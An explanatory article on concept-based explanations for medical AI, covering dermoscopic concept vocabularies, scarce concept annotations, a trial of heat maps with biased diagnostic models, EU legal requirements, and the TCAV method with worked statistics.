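# Concept-based explanations for decision support, and the annotated data they need

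## Classifiers as decision support, and what a concept is

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Concept-based methods explain an output using properties that a user can name, such as a colour, a part of an object or a clinical sign, whereas most other methods use pixels or raw measurements. The approach is of particular interest for decision support systems, which are software that advises a person who makes the final decision. A doctor who receives such advice must judge whether to follow it in each case, and is responsible either way.

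Dermatology offers a well-studied example. Melanoma accounts for most deaths from skin cancer, and in its early stages it is hard to tell from a nevus, a benign mole. Dermatologists examine suspicious lesions through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows structures below the surface of the skin. A neural network can take the dermoscopic image and return one of two labels, melanoma or nevus. The dermatologist weighs the label against what the lesion looks like and decides whether to remove it. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a classifier of this kind based on ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network. On a test set of 100 melanomas and 100 nevi, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and its accuracy on nevi) was 80 percent. Roughly one label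 in five was therefore wrong, and a dermatologist cannot tell which ones from the labels alone. Such classifiers have also been tested in patient care. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared one with dermatologists at several German centres.

### From image to score

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high gives 150,528 numbers. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. Training adjusts the weights to make the final output agree with the known diagnoses as often as possible.

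A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given image. Together they form a vector, the network's internal representation of the image at that layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) represents layer *l* as a function *f*ₗ that turns the *n* numbers of the image into *m* activations. Image networks usually arrange the activations in *c* stacked grids, called channels, each of width *w* and height *h*, so that *m* = *w* × *h* × *c*. A layer with 512 channels of 7 by 7 values represents the lesion as 25,088 numbers, none of which has a name. This is the main obstacle to explaining the network, but there is also an opportunity, because a direction in the space of these vectors can correspond to a property that people have a name for.

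The last layer reduces the vector to a score for each class, called the logit. With two classes, a single melanoma score *h* is enough. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) converts it to a number between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. The raw number is an unreliable estimate of the probability of melanoma, and Chanda and colleagues recalibrated it before they showed it to clinicians.

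The gradient is one measure of how much each part of the image contributed to the score. For the pixel *x* at position (*a*, *b*), it is the derivative ∂*h*/∂*x*(*a*, *b*), the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and all others stay fixed. If the derivative is 0.3, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the melanoma score by about 0.003. A derivative near zero means that small changes to the pixel hardly affect the score. The same calculation works for the activations of any layer, and several concept methods depend on this.

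A heat map lays such values over the image as colours, so that the user sees which pixels most influenced the output. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* reviewed 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, and Grad-CAM was the most common image-based technique among them. Grad-CAM takes the channels of a late layer, weights each by the average gradient of the score with respect to that channel, adds them up, keeps the positive values and stretches the coarse result over the image. Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, describe perturbation methods, which do not use gradients. These methods alter the input, for instance by covering one patch of the image after another, and record how the score changes. With either approach, the dermatologist might see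 a red area over the lower left of the lesion without learning which property of that area mattered.

### Concepts and vocabularies

A concept is a property that the people using the system can name and recognise in the input. Researchers often use the word more loosely. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also use it for clusters of similar images that a network forms by itself and for representative fragments of training images. Their "symbolic concept", an attribute that people define in advance, is closest to what a dermatologist needs, because she must be able to check the explanation against the lesion in front of her.

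Dermoscopy has many such concepts. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) takes its definitions from a consensus conference of specialists. A pigment network is a grid of connected pigmented lines. It is typical if the lines vary little in colour, thickness and spacing, and atypical if they vary a lot. A blue-whitish veil is an irregular, structureless blue blotch under a whitish haze. Atypical networks and veils both suggest melanoma but don't prove it, and doctors often disagree about whether a lesion shows them.

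A concept vocabulary is the fixed list of concepts from which a system draws its explanations. Chanda and colleagues compiled a list of 18. Ten are evidence of melanoma, including grey patterns, polymorphous vessels (blood vessels of several shapes) and black dots or globules at the edge of the lesion. Eight are evidence of a nevus, such as "only one pattern and only one colour". Some apply only to certain parts of the body, such as parallel lines on the skin ridges, which count only on the palms and soles. One nevus entry, "melanoma simulator", fits the definition of a concept poorly because it means that a benign lesion resembles a melanoma, without identifying a sign that someone could point to.

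Choosing the list of concepts is partly a choice of terminology. Dermoscopy has a metaphorical terminology, with "streaks" and "veils", and a descriptive one, with "radial lines" and "structureless areas". Chanda and colleagues caution that a system built on one may alienate users of the other. Ordinary clinical photographs need different terms. For *SkinCon* (2023), Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had two dermatologists select 48 terms from the established clinical lexicon. One is "plaque", a raised lesion more than 1 cm across but less than 1 cm high.

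### One lesion, three annotations

A concept annotation records whether, and sometimes where, a concept is present in an example. It may be a yes or no, or it may be graded. In *CBVLM* (2025), for example, the dermoscopic sign "streaks" can be absent, regular or irregular. It matters more whether the annotation applies to a whole class of images, a single image or particular pixels.

A dataset from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) illustrates the difference. It contains 2,594 dermoscopic images, released for a 2018 challenge, with masks for five signs: pigment network, negative network (a grid of pale lines around darker patches), streaks, globules and milia-like cysts (small, round, whitish spots). *Segmentation of skin lesions and their attributes using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reproduces two of these images, both described as melanomas. Each shows only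 one of the five signs: a negative network in the first, and milia-like cysts in the second, ISIC_0014867. The table shows how each form of annotation would describe the second lesion, assuming that someone who labels by class has entered streaks as a sign of melanoma.

| Form of annotation | Record for ISIC_0014867 |
|---|---|
| Class-level label | Streaks: present, as for every melanoma. For this lesion the entry is false. |
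| Image-level label | Milia-like cysts: present. Pigment network, negative network, streaks and globules: absent. |
| Segmentation mask | One black-and-white picture per sign. White pixels mark the cysts; the other four pictures are entirely black. |

Class-level labels take little work to produce, since a short table of classes and concepts covers a dataset of any size, but they can be badly wrong about individual images. PH2 contains 200 dermoscopic images, of which 40 show melanomas and 160 show nevi. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues count 116 images with an atypical pigment network. Even if all 40 melanomas are among these, the other 76 are nevi, so a class-level label that gave every nevus a typical network would be wrong for nearly half of them. With only two classes, a label that is "present" for every melanoma and "absent" for every nevus also just repeats the diagnosis.

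Masks can be converted to image-level labels, and image-level labels to class-level labels, but not the reverse, because each step discards information. A mask with at least one white pixel gives the image-level label "present", and counting the image-level labels within a class shows how common a sign is in that class. An image-level label doesn't show where in the image the streaks are.

Some masks in skin datasets mark only the outline of the lesion, not a concept. The ISIC challenge paper *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* (2017) treats the lesion outline, the dermoscopic signs and the diagnosis as three separate tasks, each with its own annotations. Outlines are far easier to find than annotations of dermoscopic signs. In *IMA++* (2025), Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh present 17,684 masks for 14,967 dermoscopic images, and every mask traces the lesion's boundary. These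 masks can help to check whether a network's score depends on the lesion or on the surrounding skin, but they do not mark grey patterns or vessels.

### Explaining a case, explaining a class

A local explanation concerns one output for one image, such as "The score for this lesion is high because of the grey pattern at its lower left." A global explanation concerns the network's behaviour over a whole class, such as "Grey patterns raise the melanoma score in most melanoma images." The global statement can be true even when the lesion on the screen has no grey pattern. Heat maps are local, and Kim and colleagues point out that anyone who wants a conclusion about the class has to go through them image by image.

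A developer or hospital that wants to know whether a network relies on sensible signs needs global explanations. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors need local explanations for diagnosis, because they assess the machine's suggestions case by case.

Explanations also differ in when they are introduced. A post hoc explanation, such as Grad-CAM applied to the melanoma classifier, is computed for a network that was trained without regard to explanation. This leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged, but Poeta and colleagues note that post hoc concept methods cannot guarantee that the network actually uses the concepts in their explanations. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model, most directly with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts and then computes its decision from them.

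Chanda and colleagues took this second approach for the system they showed to clinicians. It predicts the entries of their vocabulary and infers melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma criteria. Its balanced accuracy was 81 percent, against 80 percent for the plain classifier, a difference well within the margin of error. The two approaches overlap somewhat in this system. It shows where each sign lies with maps from Grad-CAM, a post hoc technique, but these maps were also part of training, where a penalty term pulled them towards regions that dermatologists had drawn.

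Built-in explanation is rarer than post hoc explanation. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which 27 of 29 studies of explainable AI on dermoscopic images used post hoc methods. They suspect this is partly because models that predict concepts need expert annotations for training, while heat maps don't. Their own training set held 2,646 annotated images. Post hoc explanations that use named concepts also need annotated images, but can need fewer. Daneshjou and colleagues used 50 images with a concept and 50 without it to locate that concept inside an existing skin classifier.

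### The missing labels

Most datasets do not record the signs that support a diagnosis. HAM10000 (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018), a common source of training data, contains 10,015 dermoscopic images and gives the diagnosis of each lesion, but not these signs. Chanda and colleagues therefore had to recruit 14 dermatologists to annotate the 3,611 biopsy-verified images of melanomas and nevi that they took from it.

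The same imbalance exists across the field. *Project Imaging-X* (2026), a survey of open medical image collections, counts about 157,500 images in dermoscopy datasets for classification. The datasets with concept annotations are much smaller. PH2 has 200 images, derm7pt has 1,011 (labelled for seven criteria associated with melanoma), the ISIC challenge set has 2,594, and the set from Chanda and colleagues has 3,611. Together they contain at most about 7,400 distinct images, less than 5 percent of the survey's total. Concept labels are somewhat more common for clinical photographs. According to *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026), 3,230 of the 16,577 images in the Fitzpatrick17k collection, about a fifth, have SkinCon labels, though only 2,217 of these remain after duplicates are removed.

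A labelled dataset can have very few examples of a particular concept. In the Fitzpatrick17k portion of SkinCon, only 22 of the 48 terms appear in at least 50 images. *TATL* (2021) reports that 1,522 images in the ISIC challenge data show a pigment network and just 100 show streaks.

Concept labels are scarce mostly because of the labour they require. A dataset's compilers can copy a diagnosis from the patient's record or the pathologist's report. But clinicians don't routinely record the presence or absence of 18 or 48 signs, so an expert has to check every image against the list. Pooling existing collections helps only partly. Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, merged four sources into 20,411 records with a common vocabulary, but only 9,047 had structured concept labels. For the rest,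 a language model had to extract the concepts from text.

The shortage affects tabular data as well as images. Payment transactions, for example, have columns with readable names such as amount, time, merchant and country, but a fraud analyst may think in patterns that span several columns and several payments, such as a run of small test charges before a large purchase. A bank's records may show which payments proved fraudulent and still have no column for that pattern.

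## Why a decision maker needs concepts and not only heat maps

Experts must spend time labeling concepts, whereas heat maps need no such labels. Whether the labels are worth collecting depends on what people do with the explanation. They may use it to check a recommendation while the case is still open, to correct the recommendation, to contest the decision afterwards, or to audit the system before anyone relies on it.

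### Four uses of an explanation

A dermatologist who checks a recommendation needs a local explanation that she can compare with the lesion during the consultation. The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that the properties it names influenced the score, and relevant to her decision. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* reports that the designers of CheXplain, a tool for analysing chest X-rays, surveyed radiologists and the physicians who refer patients to them. The clinicians wanted explanations that used probabilities and professional knowledge. Physicians tried to understand a result only when it was relevant to their own hypothesis or to the conditions they were still trying to tell apart.

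BreastScreening-AI, another tool in the same review, lets radiologists accept or reject its advice, but rejecting it also discards whatever the network got right. To correct the advice instead, the user must be able to change an intermediate value and have the software recompute the result. For example, if a system has recorded "streaks: present" and the dermatologist can see that the supposed streaks are hairs, she can change the entry to "absent". Concept bottleneck models allow this kind of correction, but a heat map has no such entry to change.

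The person who contests a decision is usually the patient or customer it affects, who often learns of it only afterwards. They need to know which of their data were used and what would have led to a different decision, so someone must have recorded the inputs and the reasons. Expert vocabulary can hinder them, since "polymorphous vessels" will mean little to most patients. Chanda and colleagues point out that developers, domain experts and lay people differ in how well they understand the subject and need different explanations.

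An audit needs global explanations, and the auditor has more time than a doctor in a consultation. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives an example from intensive care. Deasy and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in hospital from a large database of patient records, without first selecting the variables. A visit from a priest turned out to be a strong predictor of imminent death. This association may well hold at the hospital that supplied the records, but the model could make errors at hospitals where priests visit more or fewer patients. Auditors could notice the problem because the variable had a name. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends looking for such variables and comparing the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions, although the two sets may overlap.

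Images have no named columns, so an auditor has to supply the names. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) did this in *Concept attribution* for a network that finds tumours in images of breast tissue. They began with questions a pathologist might ask, such as whether the shape of the cell nuclei affects the output, or whether changes in colour leave it unaffected, as they should. They then measured properties such as the area and texture of the nuclei and estimated how strongly the output responded to each. Around 30 images with measured concepts can be enough. They argue that a physician can make sense of the question "What if the nuclei were larger?", whereas the effect of altering a single pixel has no clinical meaning.

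### The interpretability gap

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to using post hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions. Chanda and colleagues, summarising her objection, write that these explanations typically leave the user to work out why a highlighted region is relevant, or where exactly in it the relevant feature lies. They call this the interpretability gap. The user is likely to fill it with a property she already expects to matter, a tendency known as confirmation bias.

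Clinicians sometimes photograph a lesion beside a ruler to record its size. If they do this more often for lesions that worry them, more of the melanoma images in the training set will contain a ruler, and a network can reduce its training error by raising the melanoma score whenever ruler markings appear. Suppose a new photograph shows a ruler along the lesion's lower left edge, which also has a few streaks. The network's melanoma score is 2, which converts to 0.88, and Grad-CAM colours the lower left red. If the map comes from a 7 by 7 grid stretched over a 224 by 224 pixel image, each value covers a 32 by 32 pixel square, which could easily contain both the streaks and part of the ruler.

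The dermatologist examines the red area, finds the streaks and assumes that they produced the score. But two different networks could have produced the same map. In one, the streaks produce the score, which stays at 2 if someone crops the ruler out of the photograph. In the other, the ruler produces it, and cropping the ruler out lowers the score to −1, or 0.27 after conversion, which favours a nevus. With this second network, the dermatologist has counted the streaks twice, once as her own observation and again through a score that seemed to confirm it.

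A plausible sign of disease in the red area makes the error harder to notice. If the area had contained no such sign, she would have had a reason to be suspicious, although Chanda and colleagues note that she would still not know what the output was based on.

Cropping is a simple test because the ruler lies outside the lesion, but it doesn't work for signs within the lesion that cover the same area. In their paper on concept localization maps, Lucieri and colleagues observe that heat-map methods do well on simple tasks with clearly separated objects but often fail to give meaningful explanations in dermatology, where the relevant signs overlap. When a blue-whitish veil lies over part of an atypical pigment network, a red area on the heat map covers both, and even a perfectly sharp map could not separate them.

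A concept explanation would replace the red area with a statement such as "melanoma, because of streaks at the lower left". The dermatologist can look for the streaks, and if there are none, she has a specific reason to disregard the advice. This check does not help much if the streaks are present but the ruler produced the score, because a post hoc method may still name the streaks. If the vocabulary contains only dermoscopic signs, no explanation can identify the ruler as the cause. An auditor who suspects that rulers affect the score needs images in which someone has labelled the rulers, just as someone has to label the streaks.

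### A trial with 457 clinicians

Regulators have placed some hope in explanations as a safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has issued guidance calling for the logic of AI models to be as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps enable clinicians to catch a faulty model.

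The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine vignettes, which are short case descriptions, about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was an underlying cause. Two vignettes came without AI advice, to measure baseline accuracy. Six came with advice, which was systematically biased in three. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the advice with heat maps and 231 to see it without them.

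The biases were deliberately crude. According to the trial registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, one model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Another did the same for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and a third for COPD if the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the standard model made the predictions for the other two diagnoses.

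Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| AI advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Biased advice hurt considerably more than standard advice helped. Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be a moderate benefit, nothing at all or slight harm. With the standard model, the extra gain with heat maps was 1.5 points, which is also weak evidence in their favour because the intervals for the two groups overlap widely.

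The heat maps often made the fault visible to anyone who knew how to read them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one from the model with the age bias. It highlights bones outside the lungs, because bone density changes with age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. Lack of knowledge may be part of the reason. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that nearly 67 percent of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. It adds that the researchers thought clinicians might need more training with explanations, and that text descriptions might work better than images.

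The trial did not test that last suggestion, so its results are evidence against heat maps but do not show that concepts would have done better. A statement such as "pneumonia, because of low bone density" would probably have alerted most physicians. But a list of concepts for diagnosing pneumonia would normally contain signs in the lungs, and a system restricted to that list could not have produced the statement. The vignettes are also limited evidence about hospital practice, because half of the AI-assisted cases involved a biased model and the clinicians could not learn over weeks of use that its advice was unreliable for older patients.

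### Validation instead of explanation

The results fit an argument that the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made in 2021. As Chanda and colleagues report it, the argument is that thorough internal and external validation can address doubts about a network's reliability and avoid the problems that explanations introduce. Internal validation tests the network on new cases from the same source as its training data, while external validation uses cases from elsewhere, such as other hospitals.

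There are good reasons for this position. A doctor mainly wants to know whether the advice is correct. Comparing the advice with confirmed diagnoses measures this directly, whereas an explanation can be convincing even when the advice is wrong. Validation would also have exposed the biased models in the trial. A hospital that tested the pneumonia model on patients aged 80 or over would have found that it gave all of them a high likelihood of pneumonia, including those who didn't have it. A clinician who sees three biased predictions is unlikely to notice this pattern.

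Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before pharmacologists worked out how it acts. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends that clinicians approach AI as they do other medical evidence, with seven questions to ask before they trust a tool. These include whether the studies covered similar patients, what happens when the model is wrong and who is accountable. None of the seven is about explaining a single output. A well-calibrated probability also gives doctors some guidance on individual cases, because an output of 0.55 calls for more caution than one of 0.95.

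Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), including Ghassemi, go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They treat a post hoc explanation as a second, approximate model of the network. They argue that if the explanation matched the network completely, the network would already be interpretable and would not need explaining. Since it doesn't match completely, it is either unfaithful or its faithfulness is unknown. They also distinguish trust, which is psychological confidence in a system, from reliance, which rests on consistent performance and verifiable outputs. They propose that qualified experts check predictions against established knowledge and real-world outcomes, so that the scientific community can certify a system's performance without explaining its internal workings.

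Afroogh and colleagues' argument about faithfulness proves less than it seems to. An explanation can omit most of what a network computes and still be right that the ruler raised the score, and anyone with the network and the photograph can test this by cropping out the ruler. Their paper also excludes models that are interpretable by design, so their criticism applies to concepts that a post hoc method finds in a trained network, but not to concept bottleneck models.

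Chanda and colleagues reply to Ghassemi that validation is important but not sufficient. They argue that clinicians also need explanations that close the interpretability gap, so that they can justifiably trust a reliable system and diagnose better with it. Their argument is most persuasive for individual cases, because a dermatologist can't tell from an overall error rate whether the system is wrong about the lesion in front of her. Calibration doesn't fully solve this, because an output of 0.88 that depends on a ruler looks the same as one that depends on streaks. A good error rate also doesn't help a user correct an output or a customer contest one.

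However, the reply depends on users being able to tell good advice from bad with the help of an explanation. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues did not clearly show that heat maps help users do this, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that participants in an earlier large dermoscopy study mostly ignored the explanations. So explanations also need validation, especially on cases where the network is wrong. Validation and explanation conflict less in an audit. Validation can show that a network makes more errors in one group of patients, and a concept explanation may then suggest the cause, which the developer needs to know to fix the problem.

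### What European law requires

Researchers often cite the law as a further reason for explanations. Chanda and colleagues, for example, cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The regulation is much narrower than their claim that it requires all algorithm-based decisions to be interpretable by end users.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least offer human intervention and let the person express a point of view and contest the decision. The article does not require the algorithm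 to be interpretable. A dermatologist who considers a network's output and then makes her own diagnosis has not left the decision solely to the software. The rights also belong to the patient whose data the software processes, not to the dermatologist, who is the end user.

However, a system can fall under Article 22 even when a human is involved. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* concerned a German agency that calculated credit scores. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2023 that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A hospital whose doctors approved every output without reading it might face a similar challenge.

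Where the rules on automated decisions do apply, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in Case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. CDBF, a Swiss legal commentary, notes that a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be concise and comprehensible enough either.

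A company cannot refuse to disclose information simply by calling it a trade secret. It must submit the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Since this judgment, it has been fair to say that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but it does not require every algorithmic decision to be interpretable.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that state, among other things, the system's accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, override it and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.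 It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what these people might take into account.

Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to a duty to explain individual decisions. It lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, although the entry on credit scoring exempts software for detecting financial fraud. The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, as a melanoma classifier normally would be.

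In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Articles 13 and 14 but relies on the same classification of systems, so its effective starting date is less clear.

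None of these provisions mentions concepts or prescribes heat maps or any other technique, so the legal case for concepts is indirect. In the Austrian dispute, the data consisted of personal details that already had names, so the company could say which of them would have changed the result. With an image, the equivalent statement about pixels would be accurate but useless to the person affected. If a patient were told that the result would have been "nevus" without the grey pattern, they could take that explanation to another doctor.

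## Finding a labelled concept inside a trained network

A hospital that already uses a melanoma classifier may want to know whether grey patterns raise its melanoma score. The classifier has no output for grey patterns, and nobody labelled them in its training data, but the network may still have learned to represent them. A few dozen labelled images can be enough to find out. Kim and colleagues devised a method for this called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), and much later work builds on it. TCAV is post hoc, so the analyst can choose the concept after training. The labelled images form a probe dataset, which need not come from the network's training data.

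### Fitting the vector

The analyst collects a set of images that show grey patterns and a comparison set, usually of random images. She runs both sets through the trained network and records the activations at one layer *l*. Each image *x* becomes a vector *f*ₗ(*x*), which may hold 25,088 numbers.

She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. It finds a vector *v* and a number *b* such that, as far as possible,

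*v* · *f*ₗ(*x*) + *b* > 0 for images with grey patterns, and

*v* · *f*ₗ(*x*) + *b* < 0 for the comparison images.

The dot product *v* · *f*ₗ(*x*) multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The points where the whole expression equals zero form a flat boundary. *v* is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the side with the grey patterns. Rescaling *v* to length 1 gives the concept activation vector for grey patterns at layer *l*.

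Fitting such a vector proves little by itself. With 140 images and 25,088 activations, a flat boundary can separate almost any two sets, even if the labels are random. The analyst therefore has to test the classifier on images held back from training. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report in *Explaining Explainability* that these classifiers typically reach 80 to 95 percent accuracy. If the two sets are the same size and the accuracy is near 50 percent, a flat boundary does not separate the concept in that layer and the vector is meaningless.

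High accuracy shows that the layer contains information about grey patterns, but the later layers may not use it. The next step is to test whether the melanoma score responds to that information.

### From derivative to score

Let *h* now stand for the part of the network that turns the activations at layer *l* into the melanoma score. The directional derivative is the rate at which the score changes when the activations of image *x* move slightly in the direction of *v*:

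*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*f*ₗ(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*ₗ(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*ₗ(*x*)) · *v*

Here ∇*h* is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the vector for grey patterns is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one lesion is (0.5, −0.1). The directional derivative is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.22, so moving the activations by 0.1 along the vector raises the melanoma score by about 0.022. For a second lesion with the gradient (−0.4, 0.1), the derivative is −0.16, so the same move lowers the score.

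The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV = (number of images in the class with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

If 80 of 100 melanoma images have a positive derivative for grey patterns, the concept's score is 0.8. A small shift towards grey patterns would raise the melanoma score in those 80 images and lower it or leave it unchanged in the other 20.

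The 0.8 does not mean that 80 of the melanomas have grey patterns, because the calculation includes lesions without any. It also does not mean that grey patterns account for 80 percent of the melanoma score. Nor does it show that removing them would change any diagnosis, since a derivative describes the effect of a very small change and removing a sign from a lesion is a large one. Because the 0.8 is a global explanation, a dermatologist would need the derivative for her patient's image to tell whether that lesion is one of the 80.

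The score also depends only on the signs of the derivatives. Suppose the 80 positive derivatives are all 0.001 and the 20 negative ones are all −0.5. The TCAV score is still 0.8, although the average derivative is about −0.1, so a shift towards grey patterns would lower the melanoma score on average. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take the size of the derivatives into account.

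One experiment tested whether TCAV identifies what a network uses. Four networks were trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written in the picture. The word was always correct in one training set and less reliable in the others. The networks' accuracy on photographs without words indicated how much they relied on the object, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. For cabs, the object mattered more than the word in all four networks, and the scores reflected this. Fifty online workers used heat maps of two of the networks to judge whether the object or the word mattered more. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The experiment supports TCAV for concepts that are easy to separate, such as a cab and a printed word. Grey patterns and a blue-whitish veil in the same patch of skin are harder to separate.

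### Testing against chance

Because any set of images yields a vector and a score, Kim and colleagues test whether a score could be due to chance. They refit the vector many times, typically 500, with the same concept images and a new random comparison set each time, then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had received a high score for zebras, but they discarded it because it failed the test.

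Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept with random vectors directly. They fit 30 vectors for the concept, and they fit the random vectors by separating one random set of images from another. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, compares the averages:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *m* is the average score, *s* the standard deviation and *n* the number of vectors in each group. If 30 vectors for grey patterns average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 30 random vectors average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, *t* is about 7.3. A value above roughly 2.7 would be enough for their threshold of *p* < 0.01.

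A statistically significant result can still be trivial. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 differs significantly from 0.5. The runs also reuse the same grey-pattern images, so the test cannot detect another feature that most of them share, such as a ruler.

The random images also cause some instability. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that an analyst could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. They prove that the variance of the vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. The variance of the score may not fall in the same way. If many images have derivatives close to zero, a tiny change in the vector flips their signs, and each flip changes the score by the same amount however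 small the derivative. Averaging the score over *s* separate runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/*s*. An analyst with 1,000 random images can fit one vector against all of them or ten vectors against 100 each, and where many derivatives are near zero, the ten runs should give the steadier result. The random images need no concept labels in either case.

### The diabetic retinopathy experiment

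Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. The network grades each photograph of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form, in which new blood vessels grow). Doctors grade the disease by looking for particular signs, and the researchers wanted to know whether the same signs influenced the network.

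The slides Kim and colleagues presented with the paper list the signs they tested. For grade 4, these were scars from laser treatment, bleeding in front of the retina or into the eye's interior, new vessels or scar tissue, and beading of the veins. For grade 1, they were microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessels, and a category labelled HMA, which in retinal grading usually covers both haemorrhages and microaneurysms.

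At grade 4, where the network was accurate, the scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for a sign that they do not. At grade 1, the network was less accurate and often mistook mild disease for grade 2. Microaneurysms correctly had a high score at grade 1, but so did HMA, which is a sign of a higher grade. The one doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at grade 1.

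This is a good example of how TCAV can help a developer by linking a known error to a sign that a doctor can name. The link is only a hypothesis. The paper does not report retraining the network on the doctor's advice, so it is unclear whether the change would have reduced the errors. The high score for laser scars also needs careful interpretation. Doctors use the laser to treat advanced disease, so a network that responds to the scars is partly detecting an earlier doctor's diagnosis. The scars are a legitimate clue to the grade, but they can't help the network grade untreated patients.

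### Measurements instead of yes or no

Some medical signs are matters of degree. Pathologists look for enlarged and irregular cell nuclei in breast tissue, and a label of "large nuclei: present" would require an arbitrary cut-off. Graziani and colleagues avoid this with regression concept vectors. Each image in the probe dataset has a measurement *c*(*x*), such as the average area of its nuclei, and linear regression replaces the classifier:

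*c*(*x*) = *v* · *f*ₗ(*x*) + error
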